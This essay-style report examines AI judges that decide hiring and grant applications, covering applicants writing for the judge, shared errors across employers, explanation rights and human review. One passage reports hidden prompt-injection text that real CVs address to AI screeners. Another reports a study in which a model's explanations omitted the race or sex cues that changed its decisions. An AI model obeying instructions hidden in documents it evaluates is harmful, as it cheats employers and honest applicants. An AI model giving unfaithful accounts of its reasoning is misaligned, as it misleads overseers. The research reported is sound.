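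AI judges are easier to test than panels, but this helps applicants only if institutions do the testing. The tests need to use each institution's own instructions, criteria and cut-offs, vary applicants' language and background as well as their names, and be repeated whenever the model or instructions change. Purdue's programme has already used its AI judge on real applicants, but Aggarwal and colleagues list a formal fairness audit as future work.

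## Manipulated applications and errors shared between institutions

An AI judge that does well in tests can still fail once it decides alone. Institutions usually test it on applications that people wrote for human readers, but once it makes the decisions, applicants have a reason to write for it instead. Each institution also looks only at its own results, so it can miss errors it shares with others. If many institutions use the same judge, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere they apply.

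### Applications written for the judge

An applicant who fools an AI judge gains more if the AI decides alone than if it is a second reader alongside a human. When a human also scores the application, a text that fools only the AI will get two very different scores, and another person will read it.

Suppose an employer's AI judge passes cover letters that closely follow the job advert. Of the employer's 1,000 past applicants, 200 were suitable. If 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones wrote such letters, the judge would have passed 160 suitable and 80 unsuitable applicants, so two-thirds would have been suitable. The next year, most applicants use writing tools that match letters to adverts, and the proportions writing such letters rise to 90% and 60%. The judge now passes 180 suitable and 480 unsuitable applicants, so only 27% are suitable. Retesting the judge on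 the old letters would still give two-thirds.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. New applications do not solve the problem if the applicants expected a human to read them.

Some applicants hide text in their applications for software to read, including instructions to the AI judge. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden text aimed at screening software in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs. The recruitment company that supplied the CVs now uses the paper's detectors. They wrongly flagged few CVs in a small hand-checked sample, but this does not show how many cases they missed.

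### Models' preference for model-written text

Applicants can also gain an advantage without trying to manipulate anything, because language models tend to favour text written by language models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 real CVs from before AI writing tools were common. Each model tested wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the CV, then chose between its own summary and the original, seeing only the two summaries.

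The five larger models with the strongest effect favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjustment for features of the writing such as length and tone. GPT-4o had the 82-point margin, which means it chose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. The researchers also compared three models with human raters, and all three often chose their own summaries even when the raters thought the person's was better.

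In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. These figures may overstate the effect in real hiring, because forced choices magnify small preferences and an employer's AI judge would usually see more than a summary.

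In a larger follow-up, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates, in 414,000 evaluations. When the judges saw only the letters, candidates scored almost one point higher on a ten-point scale with letters from the most favoured model than with letters from the least favoured. When the judges also saw the CVs, the top model's advantage over the average fell from 0.45 points to 0.12.

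Even with the CVs, the choice of writing model could change who was selected. The researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another. In the worst combination, this difference pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Adding letters displaced about two others even when everyone used the same model. The judges gave the lowest scores to letters from two small models that are free to run on a personal computer, so applicants who cannot pay for a better tool may be at a disadvantage.

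When the judges saw only the letters, they gave the most credit for matching the job advert closely, as in the invented example. A writing tool can easily produce that match whether or not the applicant is suitable. In its 2026 tests, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations* similarly found that AI-polished prose was among the changes that made AI scores most unstable when the candidate's competence stayed the same.

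### Whether people are harder to fool, and what defences achieve

Defenders of AI judges can reply that polish and coaching sway human judges too. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and others, who found that job seekers were more likely to be hired when software helped with their writing. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that AI writing made applications much less informative and that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often as a result. The CV and cover-letter studies did not measure how strongly recruiters would favour the same texts, so they do not show that AI judges are easier to sway than human panels.

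An applicant can ask a widely available model to score 50 drafts and then submit the best one, but cannot ask a human panel to do this. If the employer uses the same model or a similar one, the applicant has in effect tested the drafts on the judge before applying.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In one, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they combined the judge's vote with those of two small models that showed little preference for their own writing. The table shows how much each judge favoured its own summaries, in percentage points.

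| AI judge | No defence | Told to ignore authorship | Vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The results show that voting, which looks like the better defence, reduces the preference, but not that it selects better candidates. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would also halve the preference, because the coins would agree half the time and outvote the judge, favouring neither text on average. The judge would decide the other half, so GPT-4o's margin would fall from 82 points to 41.

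Institutions may do better to give the judge evidence that is harder to polish, such as a work history or an interview about the applicant's project. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, adding the CV made most judges less sensitive to which writing model was used, but it made DeepSeek V3.2 more sensitive. An institution can test its own judge by having several AI tools rewrite a sample of applications without changing the facts, then checking which scores rise.

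### Ten employers and one shared judge

When several employers use the same AI judge, applicants gain more from a trick that works on it and lose more from its mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, which it calls algorithmic monoculture by analogy with planting a single crop.

Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers, each of which would wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same judge with the same criteria and cut-off, the chance is 30%, because the judge makes the same decision for every employer. The table also covers cases where the ten employers share several judges whose errors are independent.

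| Different judges among the ten employers | Suitable applicants rejected everywhere |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006% |
| 6 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 30% |

In every row, suitable applicants get three wrong rejections on average, so no employer would notice a difference in its own error rate. The table also shows why shared errors matter less where applicants have few options. A researcher with only two possible funders has a 9% chance of being wrongly rejected by both even if the funders' errors are independent.

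In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure how much errors overlap by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. They found that training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building models for different tasks on a shared underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the underlying model.

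Real hiring data shows a smaller effect than the extreme case. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose models score how applicants play online games. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 42% would reject about 3% for all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten. The excess over independent decisions remained after the researchers accounted for differences in rejection rates between positions.

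Some of these people may have been unsuitable for every position they chose. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52. The company also reused game results for up to 330 days, so one bad performance could count against an applicant at several employers even if their models differed.

### Whether human panels err independently

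The ten-employer example is unfair to AI judges if human panels also share errors. Suppose all ten panels are prejudiced against the same fifth of suitable applicants, and each panel rejects 90% of that group but only 15% of the other suitable applicants. Each panel still rejects 30% of suitable applicants overall. All ten would reject about 7% of suitable applicants (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰), which is far more than 0.0006% but much less than 30%.

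Bommasani and colleagues used the correspondence experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters to test whether companies' decisions were independent. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the CVs were designed to be about equally appealing, so this test could not detect panels that all undervalue the same unusual career. It could detect shared prejudice against a name, but the average racial gap in the experiment was too small to have much effect on the share ignored by every company.

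Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that 21% of companies were responsible for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who meets prejudice at one company may escape it at another. Human panels at different companies probably don't err independently, but the evidence suggests that they come much closer to doing so than employers that share one AI judge.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

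Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so employers can share errors even if they don't share a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

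The researchers also simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model, they would all choose the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. If the employers chose applicants at random, the figure would be 0.3%. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but it did not make the employers' decisions independent. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject.

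*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had ten models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented candidates. In 17.3% of cases, at least nine of the ten usually rejected the same candidate. The figure was 5.6% for earlier versions of the same models, before the companies trained them to follow instructions. Qualifications also had more influence on the later versions' choices, so much of their extra agreement may have been justified.

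The models shut out 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Qualifications cannot justify this gap, because the researchers changed the graduation date and left the qualifications the same. The general questions in *BiasLab*, where most models favoured older workers, would not have revealed this problem.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These high correlations call for some caution, because any two forecasters, including people, tend to be wrong together when an event surprises everyone. A study would need to give human forecasters the same questions to show that AI judges are unusually alike.

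### How a better judge can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a judge can also harm employers, even if the judge is more accurate than their panels. In a small example, two employers each want to hire one of the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A panel ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the AI judge 70% of the time. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to rank the excellent applicant second or third. The employers choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

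| Who ranks the applicants | Each employer's chance of hiring the excellent applicant | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| A separate panel at each employer | 44% | 88% |
| A panel at one, the AI judge at the other | 40.5% with the panel, 50.5% with the AI judge | 91% |
| The same AI judge at both | 42.5% | 85% |

Each of the two employers does better with the AI judge whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both then do worse than when they used panels. This happens because the employer that chooses second gets only the runner-up from the ranking they share, whereas its own panel would give it a fresh opinion. The best combination is for one employer to use a panel and the other to use the AI judge.

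This result holds only if the AI judge is just slightly better than a panel. If it ranked the excellent applicant first more than 76% of the time, sharing it would work better than using two panels. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a different model of hiring and also concludes that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

### The reply that the number of jobs is fixed

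Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared judge does not leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people miss out whether or not employers share a judge. Once the top applicant has taken a job, the applicant ranked second may become the next employer's first choice. The ten-employer example leads to a different result because it assumes that each employer hires nobody below a fixed pass mark.

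This is a good objection to treating the 30% as extra unemployment. But suitable applicants the judge ranks too low are still harmed, because less suitable people take their places. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good judge would change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications. That would not help someone the judge marks down for age or dialect.

Sharing a model can also benefit some applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer could fill only one job. When employers shared a model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them. Sending more applications also helped less. Applicants who sent 30 were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers' preferences were random. A shared model could therefore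 reduce the pressure to send many applications.

### Deliberate variety and randomness

Variety helps only if it does not reduce accuracy too much. In the simulated market, employers made the best hires when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than randomly selected ones but also more alike. Developers could instead try to make accurate models fail on different people, which is the aim of *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). An employer cannot easily check for shared errors on its own because it does not see whom other employers reject. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits that compare employers' biases.

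Another option is to average several judges' scores. Hedden and Raghavan point out that this can use as much information as separate judges and make manipulation less worthwhile, because a trick that fools one judge raises the average only slightly. They are unsure whether averaging is practical. If every employer used the same average, its remaining errors would still affect the same applicants at every employer.

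Employers can also add randomness without changing models. Suppose all ten employers in the example share a judge, but each sends a random 10% of its rejections to its own panel, which recognises suitable applicants 70% of the time. If the panels' errors are independent, a wrongly rejected applicant has a 7% chance of being recognised by a panel at each employer and about a 52% chance of being recognised by at least one of the ten. The share of suitable applicants rejected by all ten falls from 30% to about 14.5%. An employer that rejects 800 people would have to read 80 more applications, but would also find some of its own false rejections.

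## Reasons, responsibility and the claim to a human decision

Some objections to letting an AI judge decide alone would remain even if it predicted performance better than a panel, treated every group fairly and was hard to fool. People might say that institutions owe applicants reasons, that someone must answer for each decision, that applicants deserve individual judgement, or that respect requires a human judge.

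Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers most of the arguments for having a person decide and finds that none justifies a general right to it. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes mainly about governments, but he includes hiring among the decisions that machines could plausibly make. People design every AI judge, so he thinks such a right is meaningful only if it requires a person to judge the case after the machine has classified it.

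### Reasons that applicants can contest

1. An institution that rejects applicants owes them reasons they can contest.
2. Applicants can contest a decision only if they know the real reasons for it.
3. An AI judge's explanation may not be why the score came out as it did.
4. An AI judge should therefore not decide alone.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people reasons because people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in an institution's rules, planning around them and challenging mistakes. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a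 discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people without a lawyer in the family would not have complained. Applicants who see only a score cannot tell what the test measures or whether that matters for the job.

She thinks employers owe less explanation for a single hiring decision than lenders owe for refusing credit, and that personal explanations matter less when institutions use different criteria from one another. By the same reasoning, employers that share an AI judge owe fuller explanations, because an applicant who doesn't know why it rejected them may get the same result from all of them.

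Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. That is plausible for an applicant who lacks a required licence and needs only one sentence of explanation, but less plausible for one who scored 11 when the pass mark was 12. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions, and mention university admissions among the important decisions that AI now influences.

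Applicants can sometimes contest a decision without knowing exactly how the institution reached it. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming people earned the same amount every fortnight. Once people knew this, those with irregular work could show their debts were wrong without seeing the details of their own case. An institution could likewise publish its AI judge's criteria and cut-off and explain why they suit the job. Applicants could use this information to game the judge, so she recommends also telling people what actually leads to success, which encourages real improvement.

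A model fitted to past decisions has no written criteria to publish. Developers can build a simpler model that imitates it and describe that instead. But Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and would rather evaluate the systems by their outcomes. Good overall outcomes do little to help an applicant show that their own score was wrong, so institutions have a reason to prefer AI judges with written criteria.

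There is good evidence that an AI judge's explanations can mislead. The model in the CV study by Karvonen and Marks never mentioned the applicants' race or sex, even when these had changed its decisions. However, human panels also give reasons after the fact. The recruiters studied by Avery and colleagues gave low scores in the late morning, but they would be very unlikely to tell an applicant this.

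An AI judge's explanation is easier to test than a panel's. Suppose an AI judge gives a low score for initiative, with the explanation that the applicant never describes starting anything. The institution can add a sentence about starting a club to the application, then have the judge score both versions several times. The explanation was probably wrong if the scores don't rise, and at least partly right if they do. This test doesn't work on a panel that remembers the first version. Applicants usually can't run it themselves, so they depend on the institution to do it.

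### Someone to answer for the decision

1. Someone must be able to answer for a rejection.
2. Only a person who judged the application can answer for it.
3. When an AI judge decides alone, no person has judged the application.
4. Nobody can therefore answer for the rejection.

The claim that only a person who judged the application can answer for the decision is the weakest one here, because funders already answer for results that no reviewer chose. If three reviewers score a proposal 3, 3 and 6 and the funder averages the scores, the result is 4, which none of them gave. The funder answers for that 4 because it chose the reviewers, the criteria and the method of combining scores. It also chooses its AI judge, so it can answer for that judge's scores too. When the US government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the cancelling of humanities grants, the court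 did not accept that excuse.

But to answer for a decision, an institution has to find out what went wrong and correct it, or justify the decision if it was right, as well as accept blame. A funder can ask its reviewers what they meant, but a university that buys an AI judge may have no right to inspect it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* gives three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand: companies and governments keep them secret, many of them learn their rules from data, and developers build them on top of other software. An institution can reasonably claim responsibility for an AI judge only if it keeps records, can rerun old cases and can stop using the judge.

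Adding a human signature does not solve this problem. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, including the analysis behind them. A human referee would review each draft, then revise or sign it. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee may not learn a case well enough to defend the ruling they sign.

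Danaher also makes a broader argument about what he calls algocracy, in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in public decisions. In his view, public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He argues that people must be able to examine the factors a system uses, as well as its general purpose. He doubts that human review would help much, because ordinary people would then depend on the few experts who understand the system.

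His argument concerns public decisions with coercive force, so it does not apply directly to a private employer that rejects an applicant. It applies more strongly to public research funders. Researchers who sit on panels help decide what counts as good research in their field, and an AI judge would take over that role unless researchers wrote and revised its criteria.

Critics question how much people must understand a decision for it to be legitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* finds that governments have good reasons to use algorithmic support, and considers how much voters and policymakers can realistically know. Grant applicants seldom know how a human panel reached its score either. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts without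 knowing how they reach their conclusions, but he sees this as a compromise that society should move beyond if it can.

### Judging people by patterns in other cases

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an ideal called individual justice. It requires decision-makers to assess each person's own qualities and circumstances, without generalising from other people. He argues that no predictive model can meet this standard, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result. The objection to AI judges runs as follows:

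1. Each applicant deserves individual judgement.
2. An AI judge scores applicants by patterns in other people's cases.
3. A panel considers each applicant's particular case.
4. A panel should therefore decide.

Panel members can consider unusual facts, but they also generalise. A recruiter who values experience in team sports relies on a belief about other people who have played them. Without such beliefs, the recruiter could infer almost nothing from a CV about how someone will perform. A panel that must follow a strict scoring guide may also be unable to reward strengths that the guide leaves out.

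Binns is writing about models that use a fixed set of features, so the claim fits some AI judges better than others. If an applicant's grades fell while she cared for a sick parent, a model that sees only grades will treat her like anyone else with those grades. A language model that reads her statement can take the parent's illness into account if its instructions allow this, though the institution would have to test whether it does so sensibly.

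Experts who use their own judgement to depart from a formula tend to make too many exceptions and predict less accurately. But a formula's mistakes also raise a question of fairness. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that every data-driven rule misjudges some people through no fault of their own, and that usually nobody can identify them in advance. Adding one case to the training data can change the rule completely, so who loses may partly be a matter of chance. One remedy is to let applicants report unusual circumstances and have a person consider those cases, which takes far less time than having a panel read every application.

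The objection is stronger when an institution accuses someone of wrongdoing. Huq uses the example of a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend who sees the blue screen has better grounds for blaming someone than the owner, who knows only the odds, because the friend would have noticed a different colour and the owner would not. Huq thinks odds are good enough for predictions, but that punishing people on odds alone does not deter wrongdoing because it ignores what they did.

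Under this argument, an AI judge may rely on patterns when it estimates who will do well, since most selection decisions are predictions. But it may not reject someone for lying on the grounds that applicants with similar CVs often lie. Hidden instructions in a CV are different, because they are evidence about that particular CV.

### Whether respect requires a human judge

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules*, describes how supporters of machines often answer such objections. They say that human minds are also opaque and biased, so the objections show only that people need better decisions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise this kind of reply. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. One version of this thought is an argument about respect:

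1. Respect for applicants requires someone to consider them before deciding something important about them.
2. An AI judge does not consider applicants in this sense, because what happens to them does not matter to it.
3. Letting an AI judge decide alone is therefore disrespectful, even when its verdict is right.

Even if that is true of AI judges, human judges may do little better. A recruiter who spends 18 seconds on each application hardly considers each applicant. The argument seems weaker for grants than for jobs or university places, because grant panels mostly assess a project, and some do so without knowing whose it is.

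Huq also questions whether a human decision is more respectful. A hurried official can humiliate people or take a dislike to them, and having a powerful stranger examine one's faults is unpleasant in itself. An impersonal machine might spare applicants these experiences. He suspects that the wish to deal with a person may fade as machines become familiar, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also states that public preferences may change. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right in European data protection law has failed in all its aims, including protecting dignity. He would look for other ways to protect human agency.

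These replies show that a human judge does not guarantee respect, but an applicant could make a more modest complaint about reciprocity. An institution that asks people to spend days on a proposal nobody will read, or to record video answers nobody will watch, demands a lot of their attention and gives them none in return. This complaint is stronger the more work the application takes, so it is weak for a one-page form.

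Applicants seem less opposed to AI than the argument about respect suggests. In the Philippine hiring experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, 78% of the applicants who could choose between a human and an AI interviewer chose the AI, although people still made the hiring decisions. In the study by Avery and colleagues, telling applicants that AI would score their interviews had little or no effect on how many completed them.

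Both results describe people who did not yet know the outcome. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them. People reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections. The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to take credit for a person's approval than for an algorithm's, but can blame a rejection on either. If people objected to AI decisions mainly because they found them disrespectful, one would expect a larger difference for rejections. Still, being turned down for a job or a grant may feel different from being rejected as a customer, and an institution can wrong people who don't mind how it treats them.

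### Two judges that always agree

Suppose an institution uses only an AI judge, which would reach the same verdict as a human panel on every possible application. Any revision that would persuade the panel would also persuade the AI judge, so applicants could use the panel's reasons to decide what to change. The AI judge would also make an exception wherever the panel would, so nobody would lose a place because the AI judge relied on patterns. The institution could answer for the verdicts as well as before, since it could ask the panel to defend any of them. The only remaining complaint would be that no person considered the applicant, which only the argument about respect treats as a wrong in itself.

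Many people may still feel uneasy about this case, perhaps because they do not believe the assumption. A real institution knows only that the two judges agreed on the applications it tested. An applicant unlike any of those has a good reason to want a person to review their application, but that reason concerns accuracy.

### Drawing lots between near-tied proposals

Some research funders make the final choice by lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation can draw lots when its panels cannot choose between proposals near the funding line. The British Academy has drawn lots among small-grant applications that its assessors considered good enough to fund. Nobody judges which of these proposals should win, so the only reason a losing applicant can get is that they lost the draw.

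Choosing between near-equal applicants can have large effects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores were nearly identical. Over the next eight years, those just above the funding line won more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because those who missed out were less likely to apply again. If decisions this important always required human judgement, it would also be wrong to choose between such applicants by lottery.

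Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed applicants to a New Zealand health funder that used a lottery for some exploratory grants (*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, 2020). Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported a lottery for those grants and 25% opposed it. For other types of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. People who had won funding were more supportive than those who had not. Several respondents accepted a lottery provided the funder had already excluded ineligible applications and funded the outstanding ones, so that those left were truly equal.

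Lotteries therefore seem acceptable when people have already assessed the proposals, the funder admits it has no reason to prefer one to another, and each has the same chance of selection. An AI judge that rejects proposals nobody has read meets none of these conditions. A lower score implies that a proposal is worse than others, so the applicant can fairly ask why. The chances are also unequal, because an AI judge that marks down a researcher's writing style can do so in every round.

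CRANE, the cybersecurity network whose AI judge rejected half the proposals, could have drawn lots instead. Every applicant would have had an equal chance, but they would have had good reason to complain that the network had ignored their work. An AI judge that reads proposals accurately is better than a lottery at that stage, because it at least makes the result depend on what applicants wrote. The lotteries that funders use show that a person need not make the final choice, but people have already assessed every proposal that enters the draw.

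## Whether human review of each case improves decisions

Many institutions try to meet these objections by having the AI judge make a recommendation and a human reviewer decide each case. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The reviewer and the AI judge together can be expected to do at least as well as the AI judge alone only if the reviewer can tell which recommendations to accept and which to correct.

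One obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. A reviewer may reject a good applicant because the AI judge gave a low score, despite evidence in the file that the score is wrong. Or the reviewer may never look for that evidence because the AI judge flagged nothing.

### What a reviewer needs

Case review, in which a person checks one application before its outcome takes effect, requires the same time, information and authority as any real human decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that overseers must have control over their own actions and must want to do the job properly. A recruiter whose employer counts files closed per hour may have full authority to overrule the AI judge but little reason to do so. Hindi (2025) reports that Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University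 of Michigan, says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Reviewers should also form a judgement before they see the AI judge's score. In the experiment in *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading an AI summary and some user reviews. The summary had more influence on people who read it first, while the user reviews had the same influence in either order.

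Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects reviewers from its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and further under time pressure. They were drawn to that figure whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse, though moving halfway makes sense if an adviser is as good as you are.

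### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Some of the best evidence from real hiring is older than today's language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that began using an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. With the test, new staff stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain in jobs where half the workers left within 99 days.

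The researchers then measured how often each manager overruled the test. They counted every case in which a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager fills two jobs from three greens and two yellows, and hires one of each. Hiring the yellow over the two remaining greens makes two overrides. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the rate is 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

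Across 445 managers, those whose override rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less long, after adjusting for differences between locations and groups of applicants. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays to get better workers, though they had hourly output data for only about a quarter of the staff. Applicants rated green whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the lower-rated reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance.

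The study was observational, and the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. But the result held when they looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job. It shows that managers who often overruled the test did worse than those who rarely overruled it, but not that every override was a mistake. The jobs also involved a single task and no teamwork, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's own knowledge may be worth more in complex work.

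### Reviewers who followed biased recommendations

Reviewers can also overrule AI too rarely. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the US to choose three of five candidates to interview for a job, with four minutes to read the CVs. Two White men and two men from one other group were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. Each person did the task once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, some of which were biased by race. Because people had to pick three candidates, they usually chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

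| AI recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often people favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

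People followed moderately biased AI recommendations almost exactly and resisted completely biased ones only slightly. Even people who called the recommendations poor were affected. When the AI was completely biased against White candidates for well-paid jobs, this group favoured White candidates about 45 percentage points less often than people who saw no recommendations.

The participants were members of an online panel, not professional recruiters. The four main candidates were about equally good, so people could let the AI break the tie without choosing a much worse one. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether they would have followed the AI if it had recommended a clearly worse candidate. They did fail to correct a bias that couldn't be seen in any single recommendation.

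Professionals did no better in a study by the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases whether the AI was fair or biased, so they often overrode it but did not single out the biased advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

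Better AI can make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Collins (2024) describes the task as judging the applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse one. An institution therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will stay as alert after an upgrade, though it would be a mistake to buy a worse AI judge for this reason.

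### Combinations compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as selection panels do, that shortfall was 0.27.

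The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination scored 0.54 below it. The results below are from one research team that used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
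| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. By this reasoning, recruiters reviewing the AI scores in the study by Avery and colleagues would probably have made them less predictive, because the scores were better than the recruiters' own. A UKRI reviewer might have benefited from Gemma's scores, which were somewhat worse than a reviewer's.

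Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers built a system of AI agents that keeps the analysis up to date for generative AI. The October 2026 results, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), cover 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and show the same pattern as before. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone.

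This benchmark is demanding because researchers learn whether people or the AI did better alone only after seeing the results. An institution that has not tested its AI judge against its panel doesn't know which to trust, and may reasonably prefer a combination that beats people alone. The experiments also varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one kind of selection.

### What people can add

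Human review has worked better when reviewers have other evidence or the error is large. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green acknowledges a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used an algorithm's risk scores to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. A reviewer of job applications could likewise notice that the AI judge had scored a blank page or the wrong person's CV.

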